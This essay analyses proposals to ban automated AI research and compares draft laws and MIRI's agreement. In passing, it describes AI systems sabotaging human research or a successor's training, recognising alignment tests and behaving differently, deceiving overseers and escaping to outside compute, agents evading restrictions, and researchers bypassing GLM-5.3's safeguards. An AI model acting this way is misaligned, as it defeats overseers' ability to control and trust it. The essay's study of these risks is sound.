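AI systems may find it as hard as people do to give a new system the goals they intend. Salib (2024) argues in *AI Will Not Want to Self-Improve* that capable systems would therefore avoid building better ones. Training often produces goals that differ from the intended ones. In one experiment, researchers trained an AI to open chests in a setting where keys were scarce. When they moved it to a setting with twice as many keys as chests, it collected all the keys, including those it could not use. An AI that trained a successor could not be sure what goals the successor would learn, and a more capable system with different goals might compete with it or destroy it.

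Salib thinks that recognising this danger is easier than improving AI, and that improving AI is easier than alignment (giving an AI the goals its maker intends). AI would therefore see the danger before it could solve alignment, and progress would pause at roughly the human level, at least if the AI could influence it. Salib also suggests that a few such systems might cooperate to sabotage human research.

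The argument applies to systems that decide for themselves whether to improve. It is much weaker when developers direct the work, because an AI can carry out research assignments without wanting to improve itself. If it refused, the company could retrain or replace it, and if it secretly sabotaged the research, that would itself be a failure of control. Salib explicitly excludes narrow tools that people use to improve AI, and calls them a serious danger.

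AI systems have also shown little sign of reluctance to do AI research since 2024. Claude now leads about a quarter of Anthropic's model research under supervision, and progress there has sped up. This evidence isn't decisive, because AI can't yet do all of the research. But if Salib is right that AI systems would be reluctant to do this research on their own, a ban would be easier to enforce, because automation would depend on companies' decisions, which a law can regulate.

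Salib's argument also weakens part of Ord's worry about successors. A system that hasn't solved alignment can't reliably pass its own goals to its successor. But it might still damage the successor's training enough to keep the makers' goals from taking hold, which is probably easier.

### Larger jumps and wider gaps

Lermen's second claim uses about the simplest model of feedback, dC/dt = kC, in which AI's research ability C grows exponentially. This corresponds to λ = β in Jones's equation. Lermen acknowledges that the model leaves out bottlenecks in experiments, data and hardware. Estimates of the actual speed vary widely, but any large acceleration would leave less time to study one system before a much stronger one replaced it.

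If software improved eight times as fast as in recent years and training runs still took three months, software would advance by two years' worth of recent progress between one run and the next. A company could release smaller updates in between, but people would have no more time to learn from them. METR published its report about six weeks after the attack on Hugging Face ended. At eight times the recent pace, software would have advanced by nearly a year's worth before anyone outside OpenAI could read the report. Fast human-led research would cause the same problem, and limits on the pace of progress would address it more directly than a ban on automation.

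Faster progress also turns the same lead in time into a larger lead in ability. If everyone moves eight times as fast, a rival five months behind is 40 months behind at the old pace. So far, rivals have stayed close in time. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026), in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, report that GLM-5.3 can build complete cyberattacks by itself, an ability that Anthropic had first announced in a Claude model five months earlier. But if Anthropic was progressing twice as fast as before, those five months equalled about ten at the old pace, so the gap in ability may have widened.

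The feedback loop could also help companies behind the leaders. Interconnects' *GLM-5.3* suggests that Chinese companies could benefit greatly if self-improvement needs data from users, because they release models sooner.

A wide gap may even make the leader easier to control. In an essay from the series *How do we solve the alignment problem?*, Joe Carlsmith, who works at Anthropic but writes in a personal capacity, describes "burning a lead", where a company that is well ahead can slow down and spend the time on safety without losing its place. Close competition removes that option and can spread dangerous abilities to less careful companies. Fasano and colleagues, who work for Anthropic, a competitor of the model's developer, used simple techniques to get past GLM-5.3's safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time.

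### Safety research and the cost of a ban

Lermen's third claim is that AI will speed up capability research more than safety research, because capability results are easier to score. On SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software problems, the best models went from about 20% in 2024 to more than 85% by early 2026. No comparable score exists for honesty or for having no interest in power. Some safety questions are also conceptual, such as what a system should do when the people it answers to give conflicting instructions.

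Alignment tests have another problem: models may behave differently when they recognise a test. Anthropic examined the internal activity of its Mythos Preview model and found signs that it recognised the test in 29% of transcripts, though the model mentioned this in only about 1%. When Anthropic suppressed the internal signal, the model misbehaved somewhat more. OpenAI describes a model whose reasoning about its own grading became so elaborate that researchers could not easily tell whether it thought it was in an alignment test.

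These are good reasons to expect safety research to gain less from automation, but Lermen doesn't measure the difference. Anthropic's April experiment, in which Claude agents far outperformed people, shows that AI can do well at a safety problem when someone supplies a way to score the results. But the agents' method transferred poorly to full-scale models, which shows how a good score can mislead. Human researchers also find capabilities easier to measure than safety, so a ban would not remove the imbalance, though it might keep it from growing.

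If a ban covered safety research, companies would lose some of the help that automation could give them with alignment. Carlsmith considers automated alignment research important because human alignment researchers are "too scarce and slow". People could still direct safety research and use AI tools for it.

A ban would increase the total safety research done before superintelligence only if it lengthened the time available by a larger factor than automation would have sped up the work. In the invented example where automated research takes four years to reach superintelligence and human-led research takes six, the ban gives people 1.5 times as long. It therefore increases the total only if automation would have made safety research less than 1.5 times as fast. If human-led research takes forty years instead, the ban increases the total as long as the speedup would have been less than tenfold.

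This calculation counts only the amount of research. Extra time would also help governments and courts, which automation may not speed up. Carlsmith also notes that AI would need time to do the safety research. An exemption for safety research would reduce the downside of a ban, but it could also become a loophole. Salib expects a search for ways to build capable and aligned AI to turn up many ways to build AI that is capable but not aligned.

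Vincent Conitzer (2026), in *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?*, sees a deeper problem with handing all alignment work over to AI. Building the AI that does this work would be the last alignment work people did themselves, and they would have to get it right without knowing what that AI would face. Conitzer thinks having such a system is better than nothing if companies go ahead anyway, but calls relying on it a "Hail Mary".

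### The same problem with people in charge

In Lermen's scenario for an irreversible failure, a misaligned system deceives its overseers, obtains computing power outside the company, and spreads until people can no longer shut it down. This could happen whether people or AI built the system. Salib accepts that people could develop superhuman AI without using AI that improves itself. They would then find it just as hard to tell whether it had the goals they intended. GLM-5.3 and the models in the July incident acquired their troubling behavior while people still directed most AI research.

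Under a ban, researchers could also formally choose every experiment and still approve whatever the AI suggests. Conitzer asks whether a judge deciding on bail would ever overrule a computer that labels someone high-risk, even though the system is fairly simple and the work is familiar to the judge. Researchers would find it much harder to overrule a superhuman AI that recommends an experiment they barely understand.

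A ban could give people more time and more chances to notice trouble, but they would still have to work out how to control superintelligence. It is hard to say how much time they need, because they don't agree on what they are preparing for. Conitzer describes a working group that had to list the conditions for starting recursive self-improvement, at an October 2026 event run by FAR.AI, a safety nonprofit. The suggestions included fixing security holes, gaining a deep understanding of how to align more advanced systems, and making sure that the AI would not take over most of the universe with space probes.

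Conitzer thinks the members disagreed because they were imagining different outcomes. The AI might be a much stronger version of today's, still working mainly through computers. It might run factories and robots by itself but still reason in ways that people can follow. Or it might understand the world so differently that people could not give useful feedback, much as a dog could not help its owner choose between moving to Japan and Turkey. Better cybersecurity would help with the first outcome but hardly at all with the last.

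This is one participant's account of a meeting of people who were already worried. Still, it suggests that a ban meant to last until safeguards exist could be hard to end, because experts can't yet say which safeguards would be enough. It doesn't show that automated research is more likely than human-led research to produce the strangest outcome, since people could also build a system they couldn't understand.

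### Two parties deciding whether to start

A company or country might start automated research that it considers dangerous because it expects a rival to start. Conitzer models this as a game in which a party that starts gains 1 but causes each of the two parties an expected loss of r. In one version the losses add up, so if both start, each loses 2r. In the other, either all such projects end in disaster or none do, so a second project adds no danger and each party loses only r.

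The table shows what one party gets in each case.

| Who starts | Losses add up, r = 3/4 | Losses add up, r = 3/2 | Shared risk, r = 3/2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both | −1/2 | −2 | −1/2 |
| Only this party | 1/4 | −1/2 | −1/2 |
| Only the rival | −3/4 | −3/2 | −3/2 |
| Neither | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The first case is a prisoner's dilemma. Each party does better by starting, whatever the other does, but if both start, both end up worse off than if neither had. In the second, starting is a mistake whatever the other party does. With shared risk, each party should hold back if the other does. But once the other has started, holding back no longer prevents the disaster, so a party may as well take the benefit. Conitzer compares this to two tenants in a house that may be extremely flammable, each of whom lights candles only because the other does. The actual risk is probably somewhere between shared and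 additive.

In a prisoner's dilemma, each party would gain by breaking an agreement, so the agreement needs penalties. With shared risk, each party wants to keep the agreement as long as it is confident that the other will, and inspections could provide that confidence. Carlsmith reaches a similar conclusion using illustrative extinction risks of 50% if one's own country rushes to build superintelligence first, 60% if the rival does, and 10% if neither rushes. Each country then has a reason to race if the other is racing, but may have none if the other isn't.

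This more hopeful picture depends on both parties seeing the danger. If one believes that r is only 1/4, it will start whatever the other does. If the risk is shared, a cautious rival will then start too, even if it believes that r is 3/2.

Conitzer's game also gives both parties zero if neither starts. If only automated research were banned, they would continue with human-led research, which has its own benefits and could also end in disaster. For a decision about the ban, r should therefore measure only the danger that automation adds, and nobody has a good estimate of that.

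## What proposed laws and agreements would leave open

Current drafts of agreements to limit AI development differ on what the parties may not do, and the differences show which routes to superintelligence the drafters take seriously. Someone who thought the feedback loop was the only fast route could propose banning only automated AI research. Hardly any of the main proposals do that. Most also limit chips, training or superintelligence itself, which suggests that their drafters don't expect a ban on automated research to be enough.

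### Restricting the feedback loop

Khanna's Human Control Over AI Act comes closest to a ban on automated research, though he had not yet introduced it in late September 2026. According to *Ro Khanna plans a bill to ban self-improving AI, CNBC reports* (Stan, 2026), it would ban models that recursively self-improve or that independently change their core objectives, containment or shutdown controls.

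People could still do AI research, but companies would need a licence from a new federal agency to train and deploy models. The agency would also regulate the advanced chips that frontier companies use, and independent auditors inside each company would report to it. Stan mentions no fixed limit on the size of a training run, so the agency would determine how far the other routes stayed open. It could license every large run or none.

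The phrase "models that recursively self-improve" could also cover the wrong systems. If a group of Claude agents designs a better training method and the company uses it to train a different model, the agents themselves don't change, so a lawyer could argue that no model has improved itself. AlphaZero did improve itself by playing chess, but there is no need to ban that. The bill's definitions would have to settle both cases.

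The narrowest call to restrict recursive self-improvement comes from the UN human rights chief, Volker Türk, and the Future of Life Institute, a think tank that works on large-scale risks from technology. In *We must pressure AI companies*, a statement for the institute, Brakel (2026) cites Türk in urging countries to press companies to limit the practice immediately, until research has made it safe. The statement does not call for a law or a ban, and the limit would not cover human-led research or the supply of chips.

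But Brakel also wants binding independent oversight of AI, and more investment in technology for verifying how chips are used, so that China and the United States could later make a deal. Verification would help enforce a ban on automated research, which also runs on chips. It would help just as much to enforce limits on training, so the institute seems to be leaving room for a wider agreement.

The Self-Improving AI Monitoring Act, a bipartisan bill in the House of Representatives, would track how capable frontier systems are becoming at doing AI research on their own, according to *Rep. Whitesides Introduces Bipartisan Bill to Reduce the Risk of Superintelligent AI* (Office of Rep. George Whitesides). Monitoring alone wouldn't close any route to superintelligence, but legislators could use it to judge when a ban would start to make a large difference. Outsiders can't easily judge that while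 companies keep their best evidence private.

### Banning superintelligence itself

Sanders and Casar's Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act would permanently ban superintelligence rather than a particular route to it. Cappelletti (2026) reports in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* that the bill would also pause advanced AI development until a new federal department has written safety rules, and that companies would then need federal approval to deploy advanced systems. Individuals who broke the law could go to prison for up to 20 years.

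The pause would presumably stop human researchers as well as automated ones, so it would close more routes than Khanna's ban. After the pause, the permanent ban would still cover every route, but only at the final step. The Sanders and Casar summary contains no separate rule on automated research, so the department would have to decide whether companies could resume that research.

The scope of a ban on superintelligence depends on how the law defines it, and the sponsors have used different definitions. Their summary defines AI as superintelligent if it can match human performance across a broad range of tasks. *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, from the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders, describes the banned systems as ones that surpass human intelligence, could overthrow governments, or have dangerous abilities such as subverting shutdown commands.

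Whether a ban covers AI that can "match" people or only AI that can "surpass" them affects at least one route to superintelligence, running many copies of a human-level system. A ban with the "match" threshold would apply to even one such system, so nobody could lawfully run a million copies of it. If the threshold is "surpass", each copy might be legal even if the copies together could outperform any human organisation.

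The lower bar could also cover products that people already use. Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) reports that OpenAI released a model called Astra on the day Sanders announced the bill, and that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said it could be powerful enough to qualify as AGI. Reason's *Bernie Sanders' 'superintelligence' ban would criminalize today's AI* (2026) objects that, by the sponsors' own account, AI in use today has the traits they want to ban. This is a fair criticism of the broadest wording, since Sanders's office justified the bill partly by pointing to the OpenAI agents that had evaded their restrictions in July. A narrower definition would meet the objection, but it would let companies get closer to superintelligence before the law applied.

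Even with a good definition, a company can't be sure what a model will be able to do before training it. The new department's duties would include supervising the destruction of artificial superintelligence, but by then somebody would already have built one, and people might no longer be able to switch it off. While the pause lasted, it would reduce this danger.

Cappelletti thinks the bill is unlikely to pass a Republican-controlled Congress. *The Growing Push to Ban Superintelligent AI* (Perrigo, 2026) reports that British legislators have a bill with the same aim.

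OpenAI's November 2026 proposal to cap capability itself would also apply to every route to superintelligence, but its effect would depend on how capability is measured. For example, a company could stay under a cap on pretraining loss while using reinforcement learning to keep improving its models at AI research.

### Why MIRI would limit both compute and research

MIRI has drafted the most detailed agreement. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes a coalition led by the United States and China that would halt progress towards superintelligence, possibly for decades. Scher and colleagues would also prefer to regulate capabilities directly, but they use computing power as a proxy because nobody can predict a model's abilities before training.

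The main argument for limiting both computing power and algorithmic research is that AI improves through both, so if an agreement limits only one, progress continues through the other. At the rates of progress before AI contributed much, effective compute grew a thousandfold in about 2.9 years. The same gain would have taken 5.2 years if algorithms had stopped improving, or 6.3 years if training compute had stopped growing while algorithms kept improving threefold a year. Either limit alone would roughly double the time, and stopping the growth would require both.

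A limit on compute would probably slow the improvement of algorithms too, which makes it stronger than this suggests. If algorithms improved only 1.5-fold a year once training runs stopped growing, the thousandfold gain would take 17 years.

A ban alone does less than either of these limits, since it leaves both factors free to grow, though algorithms would improve more slowly.

Sanders has also introduced a bill in the U.S. Senate, the *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026). It would stop the construction of new data centers until Congress passed a law to protect the public from AI's dangers, but companies could still automate research on the chips they already had. The bill went to a Senate committee in March 2026.

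### A monitoring threshold that has to keep falling

Limits on compute also become less effective if research continues. Under MIRI's draft, anyone could keep an unmonitored cluster of chips equivalent to up to 16 Nvidia H100s. A cluster that size cost about $500,000 in 2025, so few individuals own one. At a realistic but optimistic speed, the cluster would take two years to reach 10^24 operations, the draft's limit on training, so an illegal run on unmonitored chips would be possible but slow.

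Now suppose that algorithms improve by a factor of g each year. After t years, a company needs only 1/g^t as much compute to train an equally capable model. To give the same protection as before, the largest unmonitored cluster must shrink to

16 / g^t

Under the assumptions Scher and colleagues use, the chip threshold has to fall by two-thirds every year, to about five H100s after one year and fewer than two after two years. Eventually ordinary consumer computers would be powerful enough to be dangerous. Scher and colleagues doubt that governments could monitor those computers, and think it would be wrong to try.

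The pace depends heavily on g, for which researchers have published very different estimates.

| Yearly improvement in algorithms | Until the threshold falls to one H100 | Until 10^22 operations achieve what 10^24 do now |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5-fold | 6.8 years | 11.4 years |
| Threefold | 2.5 years | 4.2 years |
| Sixfold | 1.5 years | 2.6 years |

The last column matters because the draft would allow training runs of up to 10^22 operations without approval, and 16 H100s can finish a run of that size in about a week. At the threefold rate of progress, a person with those chips could lawfully train a model in about four years that is as capable as the ones the agreement would forbid today. The lowest rate may be the most relevant, since the agreement would keep models small and algorithms seem to have improved more slowly for small models than for large ones. In that case, compute limits might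 last a decade without restrictions on research, but this is too uncertain to rely on.

Progress can also come in jumps. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the transformer reduced the compute needed 7.2-fold, equal to about two years of ordinary progress. A steady decline in the safe threshold gives inspectors time to respond, but a breakthrough on that scale might not. A new paradigm that needed few chips would be worse, because inspectors could no longer learn much by monitoring chips.

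### What the draft would forbid

The draft sets these limits on training:

| Training run | Rule |
|---|---|
| Up to 10^22 operations | No approval or monitoring |
| From 10^22 to 10^24 | US and Chinese inspectors must approve it on site, and it may use only methods on an approved list |
| Above 10^24 | Banned |
| Further training of an existing model, above 10^23 | Banned |

These limits are low. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model from early 2025, took about 4 × 10^24 operations to train, and by the middle of that year between 50 and 100 models had passed 10^24. Scher and colleagues chose a low limit partly to leave room for algorithms to improve before the agreement takes effect. The separate limit on further training covers models already released for anyone to download. Governments can't recall these models, but they could stop companies from making large improvements to them. The coalition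 could make exceptions for safety tests, self-driving cars and medicine.

Within 120 days, each country would have to move all clusters above the 16-chip limit into declared facilities or register the data centers where they already are. Private companies could still own the chips. Inspectors would track new chips from the factory, which is feasible because few companies can make them. The Taiwanese company TSMC produces about 90% of the most advanced processors, and only the Dutch company ASML makes a machine needed to produce them.

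Inspectors would also have to check what the chips were doing. Training requires chips to exchange far more data than running a finished model does, so connecting them with slow cables could let people run existing models but not train new ones. Inspectors could rerun a sample of the declared work to see whether the results matched. If they couldn't verify what a cluster was doing, its owner would have to turn it off.

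Finally, the draft restricts research on better methods for training general-purpose AI, ways of spreading training across many sites, better techniques for making AI chips, and designs for faster or more efficient chips. A research office would decide which of these projects governments must monitor and which they must prohibit. Nobody could fund, teach or publish prohibited research. Research on particular applications, such as drug discovery or climate models, would stay legal if it didn't advance general AI abilities.

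To enforce this, inspectors would interview researchers, track where they work, and offer asylum to whistleblowers. Scher and colleagues estimate that the leading AI companies employ around 5,000 researchers, of whom probably only hundreds are critical to progress. They expect intelligence agencies to notice a large secret project, but admit that a few people working on a new paradigm with ordinary computers could escape detection.

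### How AI researchers could evade the draft

Interviews and employment records are ways of finding human researchers. They would not reveal a thousand copies of Claude working on better training methods.

The draft lets companies keep running their existing models. In August 2025, Scher and colleagues judged that running those models would not obviously do much to advance superintelligence. That judgment is out of date now that Claude leads part of Anthropic's model research. A company could violate the research restrictions by asking a permitted model for better algorithms and testing them in training runs too small to need approval. Inspectors looking for large training runs might miss the violation.

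They warn that once AI can do much of AI development, an agreement would have to control how people use existing models as well as how they train new ones, which would mean more intrusive inspections. This is why they wanted governments to stop before that point.

An agreement signed in 2027 would therefore probably need its own rule against automated research and a way to enforce it. Without such a ban, limits on chips and human researchers may no longer be enough, though a ban alone would not close the other routes to superintelligence.

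### Costs and objections

Scher and colleagues concede that their agreement would mean forgoing beneficial AI, giving up America's lead, risking leaks of secrets to foreign inspectors, and imposing costs on industry and financial markets. People could keep using existing general-purpose models but would do without better ones, perhaps for decades. The exemption for particular applications would preserve some benefits, but not those that depend on more capable general-purpose models. Someone who thinks the risk of catastrophe is very small could reasonably find these drawbacks too great, but Scher and colleagues think even a 10% risk of extinction justifies accepting them.

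People would give up much less under a ban on automated AI research alone, because companies could go on improving general-purpose AI. People would get the benefits later, rather than go without them for as long as the ban lasted. But the ban would also only delay the dangers, unless someone used the time to deal with them.

Restrictions on research also raise questions about free speech. The closest American precedent is a 1946 law that made information about nuclear weapons secret by default, even if a private citizen had worked it out. In 1979, the government went to court to stop a magazine from publishing the design of the hydrogen bomb, but it dropped the case before the Supreme Court could rule on whether the law was constitutional. Restricting the teaching and publication of machine learning would affect far more people than the nuclear law did.

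Governments could abuse a system for tracking chips and researchers, though limits on what inspectors may do would reduce the danger. Scher and colleagues acknowledge this danger but think the present course is more likely to end in authoritarian rule, since between one and ten people might control the first superintelligence. Their argument is convincing only if superintelligence is likely to arrive fairly soon and to obey its owners, and MIRI itself doubts that anyone could control it.

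Another common objection is that China would continue while the United States stopped. Scher and colleagues largely agree. They estimated in 2025 that a pause by the United States alone would gain about six months before a Chinese company caught up, and that a deal between just those two countries might gain a couple of years. Sanders also thinks the most dangerous AI can be avoided only if the two countries cooperate, and compares such cooperation to the nuclear agreements between Reagan and Gorbachev.

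Critics may also object that AI could solve the alignment problem faster than people can, so a long halt would give up the best means of ending it. Scher and colleagues reply that the first human-level systems may not be able to solve the problem quickly and may not be aligned themselves. More capable systems would have a better chance, but building them would mean taking the risk that alignment research was supposed to remove.

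### A thousand experiments and one approval

Suppose an AI system proposes a thousand experiments, a person approves the list, and the AI runs them all in a week. It then interprets the results and draws up the next list. Whether a ban would slow this down depends on what the law requires of the person.

If the ban requires only a person's signature, that person might spend an hour skimming the list of proposed experiments. The research cycle would grow from 168 hours to 169, so the ban would slow research by about 0.6%. The feedback loop would also continue, because each better model could propose better experiments.

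If the law requires the person to understand every experiment, and understanding each one takes 15 minutes, the list takes 250 hours, or just over six working weeks. That makes the cycle more than seven times as long. But if the company hired enough people to have 25 reviewers, each would need only ten hours, and they could review the next experiments while others were running. The rule would hardly slow research at first, but it could slow it more later, since a hundred times as many experiments would need 2,500 reviewers. Progress would depend on human labor again, as it does in Jones's equation for human researchers.

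A stricter law could require people to devise the experiments and interpret the results, leaving the AI to write code and run the experiments. The company would then lose the AI's research taste. If Claude Opus 5.5's 2.3-fold advantage in TasteVal held throughout a company, and experiment compute carried half the weight in research, progress would slow by about a third. If that advantage kept doubling every three months, it would reach about 37-fold after a year, and research would be about six times slower than without the rule. This is a long extrapolation from small problems, but it shows how a rule that has a modest effect now could become very restrictive.

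| What the law requires of people | Effect now | Effect as AI improves |
|---|---|---|
| Approve the list | Almost none | Almost none |
| Understand each experiment | Small, if the company hires enough reviewers | Grows with the number of experiments |
| Choose and interpret the experiments | Progress perhaps a third slower | Grows with the AI's research taste |

A regulator could check how often people reject or change the AI's proposals. If they approve everything, the AI is probably directing the research. But a company could instruct the AI to add some obviously bad experiments for people to reject, so the regulator would also have to ask reviewers to explain their decisions. As experiments became harder to understand, fewer reviewers could give an honest explanation.

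Khanna's agency would have to choose between these rules, and its choice would determine whether the bill delayed superintelligence by years or hardly at all. The choice would matter little under MIRI's draft, because the coalition could prohibit experiments aimed at better general-purpose AI no matter who proposed them. Restricting what research produces has this advantage, but it also makes the restrictions much broader.

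The table compares the proposals, assuming that research does not become human-led just because a person approves a list. "Open" means the proposal adds no specific limit on that route.

| Proposal | Automated research | Human-led work on algorithms | Larger training runs | Better chips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ban alone | Banned | Open | Open | Open |
| Türk and the Future of Life Institute | Limited through pressure on companies | Open | Open | Open |
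| Self-Improving AI Monitoring Act | Monitored | Open | Open | Open |
| Khanna's bill | Banned until an agency approves it | Open, but training needs a licence | Need a licence | Agency regulates the chips that companies use |
| Sanders's data center bill | Open on existing chips | Open | Harder without new data centers | Open |
| Sanders and Casar's bill, which also bans superintelligence by any route | Paused, then up to the new department | Probably paused, then up to the new department | Paused, then up to the new department | Open |
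| OpenAI's cap on capability | Open up to the cap | Open up to the cap | Open up to the cap | Open up to the cap |
| MIRI's draft agreement | Banned for general-purpose AI, but hard to detect | Banned for general-purpose AI | Banned above 10^24 operations | Research restricted |
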